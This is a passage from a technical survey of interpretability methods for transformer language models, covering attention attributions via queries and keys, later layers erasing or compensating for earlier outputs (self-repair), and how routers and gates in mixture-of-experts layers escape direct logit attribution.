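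Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation scales caused the errors in size. As in the converted GPT-2 XL, a constant scale does not limit the effect of an unusually long vector. They also point out that the residual stream grows rapidly from layer to layer, so a layer can weaken old information by writing something larger. This weakening happens only through the scale, so the graph does not attribute it to the new content.

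These tests provide little evidence about attention, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in the original model too. The cosine of 0.8 therefore measures agreement with a version of the model whose heads cannot change where they attend. They also note that freezing attention almost guarantees that an experiment will confirm a direct edge, so only the later steps are a real test. They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its value, instead of switching it off, to change the output noticeably. They attribute this partly to mechanisms that their features capture incompletely.

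### Aunt Sally and the end of World War II

Attention matters more when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier name to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the logit itself. It shows what the model copied but not why it copied that word. The model presumably used induction, copying "Sally" because it followed the previous "Aunt".

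An example with invented numbers shows how the graph misses this. Suppose the "Sally" feature has an activation of 5, a head gives its position an attention weight of 0.6, and the head's copying matrix contributes a factor of 0.5. The edge is then $5\times0.6\times0.5=1.5$. Suppose also that the weight would have been 0.1 without the match between the two "Aunt"s. The edge would then have been $5\times0.1\times0.5=0.25$. The match is responsible for 1.25 of the 1.5, but the graph assigns the whole edge to "Sally".

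The omission matters even more in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended, offering (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model chose B. The main source in the graph is a feature that marks tokens following "(B)", and there is also a direct path from the letter itself. These paths don't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

Outside the graph, the researchers found three features that were active on correct answers and had a large effect when changed. They guessed that the final position picks the right option by attending to a "correct answer" feature. They could not test this with the graph because that step happens in queries and keys.

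### Splitting the attention score into pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include queries and keys. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few active features, on the residual stream at every layer. At the query position $t$ and key position $j$, this gives

$$x_t=\sum_i f_iv_i+b+\epsilon_t,\qquad x_j=\sum_k g_kv_k+b+\epsilon_j ,$$

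where $f_i$ and $g_k$ are activations, the $v$'s are feature vectors, $b$ is a bias and the $\epsilon$'s are reconstruction errors. The attention score then splits into pairs as it does for components, with one term for each pair of features,

$$\frac{f_i\,g_k\;v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K v_k}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

together with terms that involve the bias and the errors. These terms, called QK attributions, add up to the score exactly if the normalisation before the head stays frozen. Franco and colleagues' method also decomposes attention scores, but into directions that it finds in each head's weights. Kamath and colleagues use features with a description that applies across the model, so a researcher can read a pair as, for example, "a first name looking for a title".

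This explains one score in one head, but a model has thousands of such scores for every prompt. To find the ones that matter, Kamath and colleagues compute each head's share of each edge, which they call a head loading. In the original graphs, an edge could span many layers and pass through any sequence of heads. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 routes through each layer, including the residual connection. Across five layers, that makes 371,293 possible paths, without counting the different token positions a path could pass through.

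They avoid this by connecting features only in adjacent layers. An edge then has one part that goes through the residual connection, one through the MLP and one through attention. The attention part is a sum over heads:

$$\sum_h a_sa_t\,\bigl(v_t^\top W_O^hW_V^hv_s\bigr)\,A^h_{p_t,p_s},$$

where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the positions of the source and target. Each term is one head's loading. Kamath and colleagues look for an important edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and read those heads' QK attributions.

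MLPs are no longer linear in the graph, because sparse autoencoders describe the residual stream between layers without replacing the MLPs. The explanation of an MLP step may therefore apply only very close to the observed prompt. Kamath and colleagues accepted this limitation because two alternatives that replaced or re-described the attention outputs accumulated larger errors.

The loadings still use the observed attention weights, and the method gives no single figure for how much "Aunt" contributed to the "Sally" logit through attention. A researcher has to connect the two parts of the explanation and test the result by intervention.

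### Interventions on queries and keys

In the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries the edge from the earlier "Sally". Their QK attributions suggest that they attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". In those heads, "first name" features in the query matched "title preceding name" features in the key.

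Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys of selected heads, without changing what those heads would copy. When they removed the features, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They attribute this to other heads in later layers, which start attending to "Sally" and compensate if their patterns aren't frozen. If so, tests with frozen patterns can make a mechanism look easier to disrupt than it is.

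They also extended the prompt to "Aunt Mary Sue" and had the model continue after "Aunt Mary". "Mary" features in the query matched "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and aunt-and-uncle features separately matched each other. The two kinds of match interacted little. Even a simple repetition therefore involved at least two criteria, plus a general tendency to attend to names.

For the World War II question, the relevant heads had some tendency to attend to "correct answer" features on any prompt, and a stronger one when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, again only in the keys, and report that the results supported the mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to draw on features for 1945 and for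 the end of the war, but error nodes obscured their other inputs.

In another test, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered yes, then no when they changed "yellow" to "red". They had expected the model to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Both answers received strong inputs from features on the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs did not clearly explain why the answers differed.

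However, different heads carried the information. One group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together. Another group, the discordance heads, did so when they did not. "Yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect.

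They then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries on the original prompt. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no, even at moderate strengths. Amplifying the output of just one head could also reverse the answer. The same heads seemed to check whether 18+5=23 was correct. In that case, a feature for numbers five apart interacted with the "5".

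In the banana test, changing only the queries reversed the answer, which is good evidence for an effect the original graphs would have missed. The test doesn't show how often the method works, because Kamath and colleagues present selected prompts and give no success rate over a larger sample. They also chose how strongly to change each feature, and a large enough change can put a head into a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

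### An attention score is not an attention pattern

QK attributions, like UNPACK, explain one position's score without comparing it with the others. Suppose a head can attend only to position A, with score 6, and position B, with score 3. It gives A 95 percent of its attention. If A is removed, B gets all the attention, although B's score and its QK attributions are unchanged. Explaining why B got so little attention at first requires comparing the two scores.

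Kamath and colleagues compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, so they have the information needed to find important competition between positions, but no automatic way to pick it out. This was still a problem in May 2026, when *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool for studying heads over a broad range of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues note that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A a higher score than B. Their method examines one pair of positions at a time, so it would not reveal such a rule.

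Another difficulty is that with a hundred active features at each position, a single attention score includes a term for each of 10,000 feature pairs. Researchers read the largest terms, but many small ones could together matter just as much. Both positions also have reconstruction errors, and any term that includes one has no interpretation.

Even when the feature pairs in a head's QK attributions are interpretable, they may not reveal a general rule for where the head attends. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Its QK attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the pair seems to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. The cutoff was not apparent from the individual explanations.

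The same study changed the interpretation of the head that selected answers in multiple-choice questions. None of the ordinary text that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to find any content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it, whether the task is choosing an answer, classifying sentiment or continuing a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, though they examined only a handful of examples. The original explanation may be accurate for the World War II prompt but describe the head's general behaviour poorly.

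QK attributions did help explain a head whose attention patterns looked random. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 87 percent of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The top feature pair was "Ivory Coast" in the query and "Zambia" in the key. An earlier head had copied Zambia features from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, to the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 8 percent.

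This fits a more general pattern they found in the head, which tends to attend to things that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended most to the foreign city.

### Replacing attention as well as the MLPs

Transcoders made MLPs easier to describe, so several groups have tried to find a similar replacement for attention. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained "multi-token transcoders" in *Progress on Attention*, preliminary work that predates the July 2025 paper. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the original heads' patterns, so it can represent one behaviour that the model spreads across several heads.

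Luger and colleagues trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When each feature could use only one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that models spread attention behaviours across heads. The evidence is indirect, though, and they say they still have no confirmed example of such a behaviour in a real language model. If such behaviours are common, explaining heads one at a time will often be misleading.

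Multi-token transcoders take the original attention patterns as given, so they don't explain where heads attend. Jermyn and colleagues also tried training a whole replacement layer with many simple heads that form their own patterns. Some of these heads seemed interpretable, but the researchers could not get the training to work well. In another attempt, they let each query feature interact with only one key feature, to avoid the huge number of pairs. With a reasonable number of active features, this did not reproduce the original patterns accurately enough.

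He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained Lorsa, a replacement for attention layers that has thousands of heads, few of them active at a time. Each head can write in only one direction, which makes its output easier to describe. Lorsa also learns its own queries and keys. The researchers report cleaner versions of induction heads and other familiar types. Luger and colleagues object that a behaviour such as copying, which needs many output directions, is split across many Lorsa heads, and that the queries and keys remain complicated.

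Since April 2026, the interpretability website Neuronpedia has let users generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa with MLP transcoders. The graphs include attention as separate nodes and list the query and key features that led each node to attend to a position (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). These lists explain Lorsa's attention, which may form differently from the original heads' attention. The announcement doesn't include a measure of how closely the two match.

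Another approach is to change the model so that fewer heads matter. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse, then compared attribution graphs before and after. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90 percent of the attribution. The graphs are much easier to inspect, but they explain the changed model rather than the original, as with the GPT-2 models that have a constant normalisation scale.

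### Measuring the unexplained part of a score

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented a method at the ICML conference that needs no learned features. It starts from a property that might determine where a head attends, such as whether an item belongs to the requested category. They collect queries $q$ with keys $k$ that match on this property and keys that do not, and compute

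$$\Delta C=\mathbb E[qk^\top\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb E[qk^\top\mid\text{no match}] .$$

If the two sets of keys are otherwise alike, anything unrelated to the property cancels in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in which the head's queries and keys represent the property.

They applied this to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct. In heads that pick out items of a category from a list, one direction was enough for each of five categories, including fruits and animals. Swapping two keys' content in the resulting five-dimensional space moved much of the attention from one item to the other, but not all of it, so the heads evidently used something else as well.

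In a second task, the prompt listed nine objects in nine boxes, and the model had to say which box held a particular object. Some heads used both the object's identity and its place in the order. They usually used two or three directions for order and nine or ten for identity. Swapping either kind of information between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

Since a score is linear in the query when the keys are frozen, Lee and colleagues could split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and so divide each score the same way:

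$$s_j=s_j^{\text{order}}+s_j^{\text{identity}}+s_j^{\text{rest}} .$$

The last term is the part of the score that the two properties leave unexplained. If their directions overlap, the method credits the shared part to the property removed first, which in this study was order. The method finds only properties that the researcher thought to test. Like QK attributions, it explains scores, so a small unexplained part would not guarantee a small error in the attention weights or in the model's output.

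## Outputs that later layers erase or replace

A later component can undo what an earlier one wrote. Suppose that head P adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", that head N reads P's output and writes its negative, and that everything else adds 1. (The example ignores normalisation.)

| Run | P | N | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2 | −2 | +1 | 1 |
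| P removed | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| N removed | +2 | 0 | +1 | 3 |

DLA gives +2 for P and −2 for N. Both terms are correct, and with the remaining 1 they add up to the model's actual output. They make P look like the main reason the model prefers "Mary", but removing P changes nothing. If N wrote −2 whatever P did, the DLA terms would be the same, but removing P would lower the difference to −1, so only an intervention can distinguish the two cases.

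### A head whose output disappears

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components clear space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers of eight heads each. They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ remained in a later vector $a$ with the projection ratio

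$$\text{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

When $a$ is the residual stream, a ratio near 1 means the output is still fully present, and a ratio near 0 means it is gone.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2) stayed at about 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to a median of 0.12 after the attention step in layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads, 2.2 to 2.7, wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7 percent of the output (interquartile range 70 to 113 percent).

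Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to head 0.2 by subtracting its output from the vectors they use to compute their values. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on that input. Because the intervention changed only the values, this erasure follows the value path. An attribution that traces copying through frozen attention patterns could therefore detect it, but DLA counts only head 0.2's direct output.

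The erasure also shows up in the logits. For the model's two most likely next tokens, the DLA of head 0.2 correlated at −0.70 with the DLA of what the erasing heads wrote in response. On average, those heads cancelled about 0.6 logits for every logit that DLA attributed to head 0.2.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts whose natural next token has a row in the output matrix that aligns with head 0.2's output.

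| Prompt | Two leading tokens | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom, top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State, University | 1.89 |
| A Python class whose second line starts with "def" | a double underscore, get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church, church | 0.94 |

DLA gave head 0.2 a significant term in favour of the leading token in each case. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its term hardly changed, whereas the terms of four other heads with high DLA changed greatly. Head 0.2 favours "bottom" about as strongly in a text about something else, so it is not computing where things are in the cupboard.

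They conclude that head 0.2 doesn't directly contribute to these four predictions. The replacement test doesn't fully establish this, because it measured the head's own term instead of the model's logits. A head that always pushed slightly toward "bottom", with nothing cancelling it, would give the same result. The correlation with the erasing heads is better evidence that the push is mostly cancelled. They recommend comparing DLA across prompts with different correct answers, which would expose a constant term like this one, and using activation patching.

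### Partial erasure in newer models

GELU-4L is tiny, and the study examined only one of its heads closely. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in seven model families. They compared what each layer adds to the stream, attention and MLP together, with what the next layer adds. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to oppose each other, but layers further apart did not. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, with a minimum of about −0.4. GPT-2 and Phi lacked the pattern. OLMo 7B did not show it 5 percent of the way through training but had begun to develop it by 21 percent, so models learn it.

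If two layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. This is much less than the 90 percent in GELU-4L, but the removal is selective. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer's response as linear and found that the response fully reversed some directions while reinforcing others by about half. When they multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2, the next layer's opposing output grew roughly in proportion, so the second layer was responding to the first.

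An early layer's DLA can therefore include content that the next layer removes. It is unclear how much this distorts logit attributions, because the study compared whole vectors, not their effects on logits. The pattern is also strongest in the first two thirds of a model, whereas the large terms in the Qwen examples above came from the last few layers.

A large negative term isn't by itself evidence of erasure. In the models that *Through the Looking Glass* examined, thousands of components pushed down any given token, and a random token received about as much negative contribution as positive. A token that narrowly lost had almost the same ratio of negative to positive contributions as one that was merely a candidate.

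### Self-repair after a head is removed

A related problem is that ablating a component sometimes changes the output less than DLA implies. Wang and colleagues found that backup heads took over when they disabled GPT-2 Small's name movers. *The Hydra Effect* reported compensation when whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model were ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, using models that are now old: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia (160M, 410M and 1B), and LLaMA 7B.

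They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} ,$$

where the first term is the change in the correct token's logit and the second is the change in the head's "direct effect". They measure that effect at the original run's normalisation scale, so it is a frozen-scale effect, or DLA. Suppose a head has a DLA of 0.5 and its replacement has a DLA of about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

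For each head, Rushing and Nanda averaged their results over the 2 percent of tokens on which its DLA was highest. When they removed a head in the later layers, self-repair often made up for some of the loss, but usually not all of it. Removing a head in the early layers often did more damage than its DLA implied.

Self-repair varied widely around these averages. For a single head, it could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's whole DLA on another, so that removing the head raised the correct logit. One head in Pythia 410M had substantial DLA values but showed no clear relation between DLA and the effect of ablation. The paper gives no overall percentage for self-repair, because dividing by DLA produces extreme values when DLA is close to zero.

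### The part due to normalisation

Some self-repair happens even when no later head or MLP responds, because ablating a head also changes the final normalisation scale. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it tends to shorten the final vector and reduce the scale. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct logit attribution is 0.5, and the original scale is 1.02 times the new one. Dividing by the smaller scale raises the logit to 15.30, and removing the head's contribution, which is now 0.51, lowers it to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

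Rushing and Nanda attribute "possibly 30%" to normalisation, but they use this figure for two different quantities. In their introduction it is a share of self-repair. In their analysis it is the repair due to normalisation divided by the head's DLA, with each token's result clipped to between 0 and 100 percent. In the example above, normalisation accounts for all of the self-repair, and that repair equals 58 percent of the head's DLA. The figure is safest read as they describe it, as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement.

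Later work on name completion found that normalisation played a smaller role in repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) ablated heads that copy the correct name in six Pythia models. From the paper's averages, normalisation accounts for 3 to 18 percent of the total repair. The paper measured the difference between two names' logits, which was only about 4, so a change in scale had less effect than it does on one large logit. This may partly explain the smaller share.

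### Erasers and backups

Erasure can produce self-repair. If head P writes 2 and a later neuron writes −1.4 in response, removing P also removes the −1.4. The output therefore falls by 0.6 instead of 2, and the difference of 1.4 counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports that when a head just before the last MLP of Pythia 160M was ablated, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. A few neurons could account for much of the repair. In LLaMA 7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 restored at least 10 percent of one head's direct logit attribution in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts, and many others made small changes that largely cancelled out.

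Attention heads can behave in the same way. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress the correct name less when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to these two heads and finds that the backup heads use a different mechanism.

Backup heads can be almost undetectable until another component fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper also proves that, in the intact model, a completely inactive backup can have the same output, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component.

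They therefore ablated every other head both with and without the name movers present, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew when the name movers were removed. When a known backup head was paired with a head that was not a known backup, this ranking placed the backup higher in 94 percent of pairs, compared with 67 percent for the best ranking based on the intact model.

### Less repair in larger models

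Gupta and colleagues split self-repair into parts that add up exactly. The table shows what happened when they removed heads with a combined DLA of about 0.8 logits. A positive number in the three middle columns means the damage was reduced, and a negative loss means the output improved.

| Pythia model | DLA removed | Suppressing heads | Other heads and MLPs | Normalisation | Loss at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
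| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered the whole loss and slightly more, while the two largest recovered about a third. DLA was therefore a much better guide to the effect of ablation in the larger models, at least for this task. In the 410M model, the recovery came mostly from suppressing heads that suppressed less after the ablation, while in the 1B model it came from other heads. With only one model of each size, some of these differences could come from the particular training run. Gupta and colleagues also found repair in Llama 3.1 8B, so it is not confined to older models.

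A small net repair can also hide large responses. In the 12B model, the heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups restored only 0.07 logits in total. But holding 34 of them at their original outputs raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Holding the suppressing heads fixed as well raised it to 1.02, more than the DLA removed by the ablation, so some of the remaining components were evidently making the damage worse.

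### Which number is the true contribution?

A component's total effect is smaller than its direct effect whenever later components compensate for part of its removal. The difference alone doesn't show which number describes the component better. Across the invented cases below, P's DLA and total effect stay the same, but the later head Q plays a different role. The cases ignore normalisation, so P's direct effect equals its DLA.

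| Role of Q | P's DLA | P's total effect | Q's DLA | Q's total effect | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases 90 percent of P's output | 2 | 0.2 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Writes 1.8 only if P is missing | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When Q is an eraser, P's total effect of 0.2 is the better description, because most of what P wrote never affected the output. The same figure is misleading if Q is a backup. P did supply the 2 logits in this run, and its total effect is small because Q would have replaced most of them if P had been removed. Measuring P alone cannot show whether Q is an eraser or a backup.

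Neither number is therefore P's true contribution, and neither gives the joint effect, which someone needs to know to disable the behaviour. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit often requires only judging whether a component matters, so partial self-repair may do little harm there. This doesn't help when backups are as complete as those in GPT-2 Small.

### Is self-repair a product of ablation?

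Models do not normally run with a head removed, so the term "self-repair" may mislead by suggesting a mechanism that exists to fix damage. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can create internal states that no input would produce, and that some apparent repair may be a side effect. The repair due to normalisation supports this view because it follows from arithmetic. The choice of replacement for the head's output also affects the result, which supports the same view. For one head in Pythia 160M, the normalisation scale shrank on 91 percent of high-DLA tokens when they used the head's output on other text, and on 100 percent when they used zeros.

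There is also good evidence that self-repair is more than a general reaction to strange activations. Gupta and colleagues left the heads of Pythia 410M active but rounded their weights to 4-bit precision. The ten affected heads lost 1.70 logits of DLA, while the output fell by only 0.54. The rounding was deliberately crude, so this is still an unusual state for the model. The response also depends on which heads are missing. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method no longer found the name movers' backups, which is hard to explain as a general reaction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, heads compensated even when Kamath and colleagues changed only the keys of selected heads.

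Training may strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on name completion increased the self-repair of name mover head 9.9. It suggests dropout and a growing number of backup heads as causes, but calls for further investigation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components respond to an ablation in the same way as they respond to ordinary changes in their input. They studied true-or-false judgements in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved them in steps between their values on a statement and on a matching statement with the opposite answer. With $\lambda=1$ for the original value and $\lambda=-1$ for the opposite one, a later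 unit's contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda .$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, meaning they contributed more as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of $\lambda$ predicted those at two values in between fairly well. The main neurons stayed within their natural range in these tests, so the responses don't require extreme activations. The tests showed no sign of a threshold at which a repair mechanism switched on. Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses the researchers checked.

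This fits anti-erasure well, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the normal run. Several of their units do oppose the verdict at $\lambda=1$, but a negative slope alone doesn't establish opposition. A unit with $\text{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-1$ contributes 0 in the normal run and 1 at $\lambda=0$, as a dormant backup would. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task and chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion with negative slopes may differ elsewhere.

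## Gates, routers and norms inside one mixture-of-experts layer

DLA gives every head and neuron a term, even if a later layer erases its output. Other parts of a transformer have no term, because the model uses their outputs inside a block and never adds them to the residual stream. GPT-2 already had several of these non-residual submodules, and newer models have more. Many of these newer models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which replace the MLP in a layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the top ten models with a published architecture in one public ranking were all MoE models.

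### A vector's route through one layer

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight MoE model with 48 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads and 128 experts, eight of which run for each token.

Suppose the residual vector $x_t$ enters one of these layers. RMSNorm rescales it, and the heads compute queries, keys and values from the result. The 32 heads share four sets of keys and values, so a change to one key can redirect eight heads. The model then normalises each query and key again, and rotates each by angles proportional to its position (rotary position encoding). If $\hat q_t$ and $\hat k_j$ are the normalised query and key and $R$ is the rotation, the attention score is

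$$s_j=\frac{(R_t\hat q_t)\cdot(R_j\hat k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\frac{\hat q_t^\top R_{j-t}\,\hat k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

which depends on the distance between the two tokens but not on their absolute positions. After the softmax, the model adds the heads' outputs to the stream.

A second RMSNorm produces the vector $h$ that the router and the experts read. The router gives the experts scores $r=W_gh$ and selects the set $\mathcal E$ of the eight highest. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, write the layer's output as

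$$y=\sum_{j\in\mathcal E}g_j\,f_j(h),\qquad g_j=\frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal E}e^{r_i}} .$$

Each expert $f_j$ is a gated MLP. It computes two numbers for every neuron, a gate value and a content value, and multiplies them:

$$f_j(h)=W_{\text{down}}\bigl[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\bigr],\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z).$$

The model adds $y$ to the stream, and the layer is finished. The table lists the parts that added nothing.

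| Submodule | What it multiplies or selects | Why it has no term |
|---|---|---|
| Norm before attention | Multiplies everything the heads read by one scale | The stream keeps the unnormalised vector |
| Query and key projections | Select which positions a head reads | They produce only attention scores |
| Query and key norms | Multiply each query and key by its own scale | They affect only the same scores |
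| Rotary position encoding | Rotates queries and keys | It affects only the same scores |
| Norm before the experts | Multiplies what the router and experts read by one scale | The stream keeps the unnormalised vector |
| Router | Selects eight experts and multiplies their outputs | Its scores become weights on those outputs |
| Gate projection | Multiplies each neuron's content value | Only the product goes on to the stream |

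The value, output, up and down projections don't have terms of their own either, but a component's term can pass through them because they are linear. Rotary encoding is the only entry in the table that the stream can't affect, since its angles depend only on position.

The submodules still affect the terms of other parts. For neuron $i$ of expert $j$,

$$\text{DLA}=g_j\cdot\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot h)\cdot(w_{\text{up},i}\cdot h)\cdot\frac{w\cdot w_{\text{down},i}}{\rho_0}.$$

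The first three factors are numbers observed in the run. DLA attributes their product to the neuron, regardless of which components caused the router to choose the expert or the gate to open.

### Two components at one gate

Suppose components P and Q each add 1 to a neuron's gate value and 1 to its content value. Ignoring the SiLU function, the neuron's activation is

$$(1+1)\times(1+1)=4 .$$

With only P or only Q present, the activation would be $1\times1=1$. Each therefore contributes 1 on its own, and the remaining 2 is an interaction term, equal to P's gate value times Q's content value plus Q's gate value times P's content value. With SiLU included, the activation is 3.52, the separate contributions are 0.73 each, and the interaction is 2.06.

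Removing either component lowers the product from 4 to 1, so the two reductions sum to 6. Multiplying each component's writes by the gradient gives 4 for P and 4 for Q, a total of 8, because the method counts the product once through the gate and once through the content. *RelP* (2025) avoids this doubling by halving the gradient at each such product, giving P and Q 2 each. The total is then correct, but the equal split is a convention. If P had written only to the gate and Q only to the content, the rule would still give them equal shares, whereas freezing the gate in that case would give all the credit to Q.

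Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the halving rule in Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated MLPs but no router. They also froze the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and the $\sigma(z)$ in SiLU, then ranked MLP neurons by their attribution on prompts such as "The parents", where the model has to prefer "are" to "is". When they kept about 200 neurons and replaced the others with their averages, the original model retained almost all of its preference for the correct verb. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points between two inputs, needed ten backward passes instead of one and did worse in almost all settings.

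This is good evidence that the combined rules find important neurons, but it doesn't test the halving rule alone, because Arora and colleagues also changed how they treated attention and normalisation. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task too, and a good ranking doesn't require accurate shares.

### A small write that changes the expert

A router can switch abruptly, while a gate varies smoothly. Suppose a router must choose one of two experts, A and B, which score 0.51 and 0.49. A would add 3 to the logit difference and B would subtract 1. An earlier component contributed 0.03 of A's score and directly added 0.01 to the logit difference.

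| | Score of A | Score of B | Expert that runs | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component present | 0.51 | 0.49 | A | +3 |
| Component removed | 0.48 | 0.49 | B | −1 |

Removing the component lowers the logit difference by 4.01, but its direct logit attribution (DLA) is only 0.01. A gradient gives the same 0.01, because an infinitesimal change leaves expert A selected and a single selected expert always has a weight of 1.

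With eight selected experts, a small write usually swaps the eighth for the ninth. At the moment when their scores are equal, the layer's output jumps by

$$g\,(f_{\text{new}}(h)-f_{\text{old}}(h)),$$

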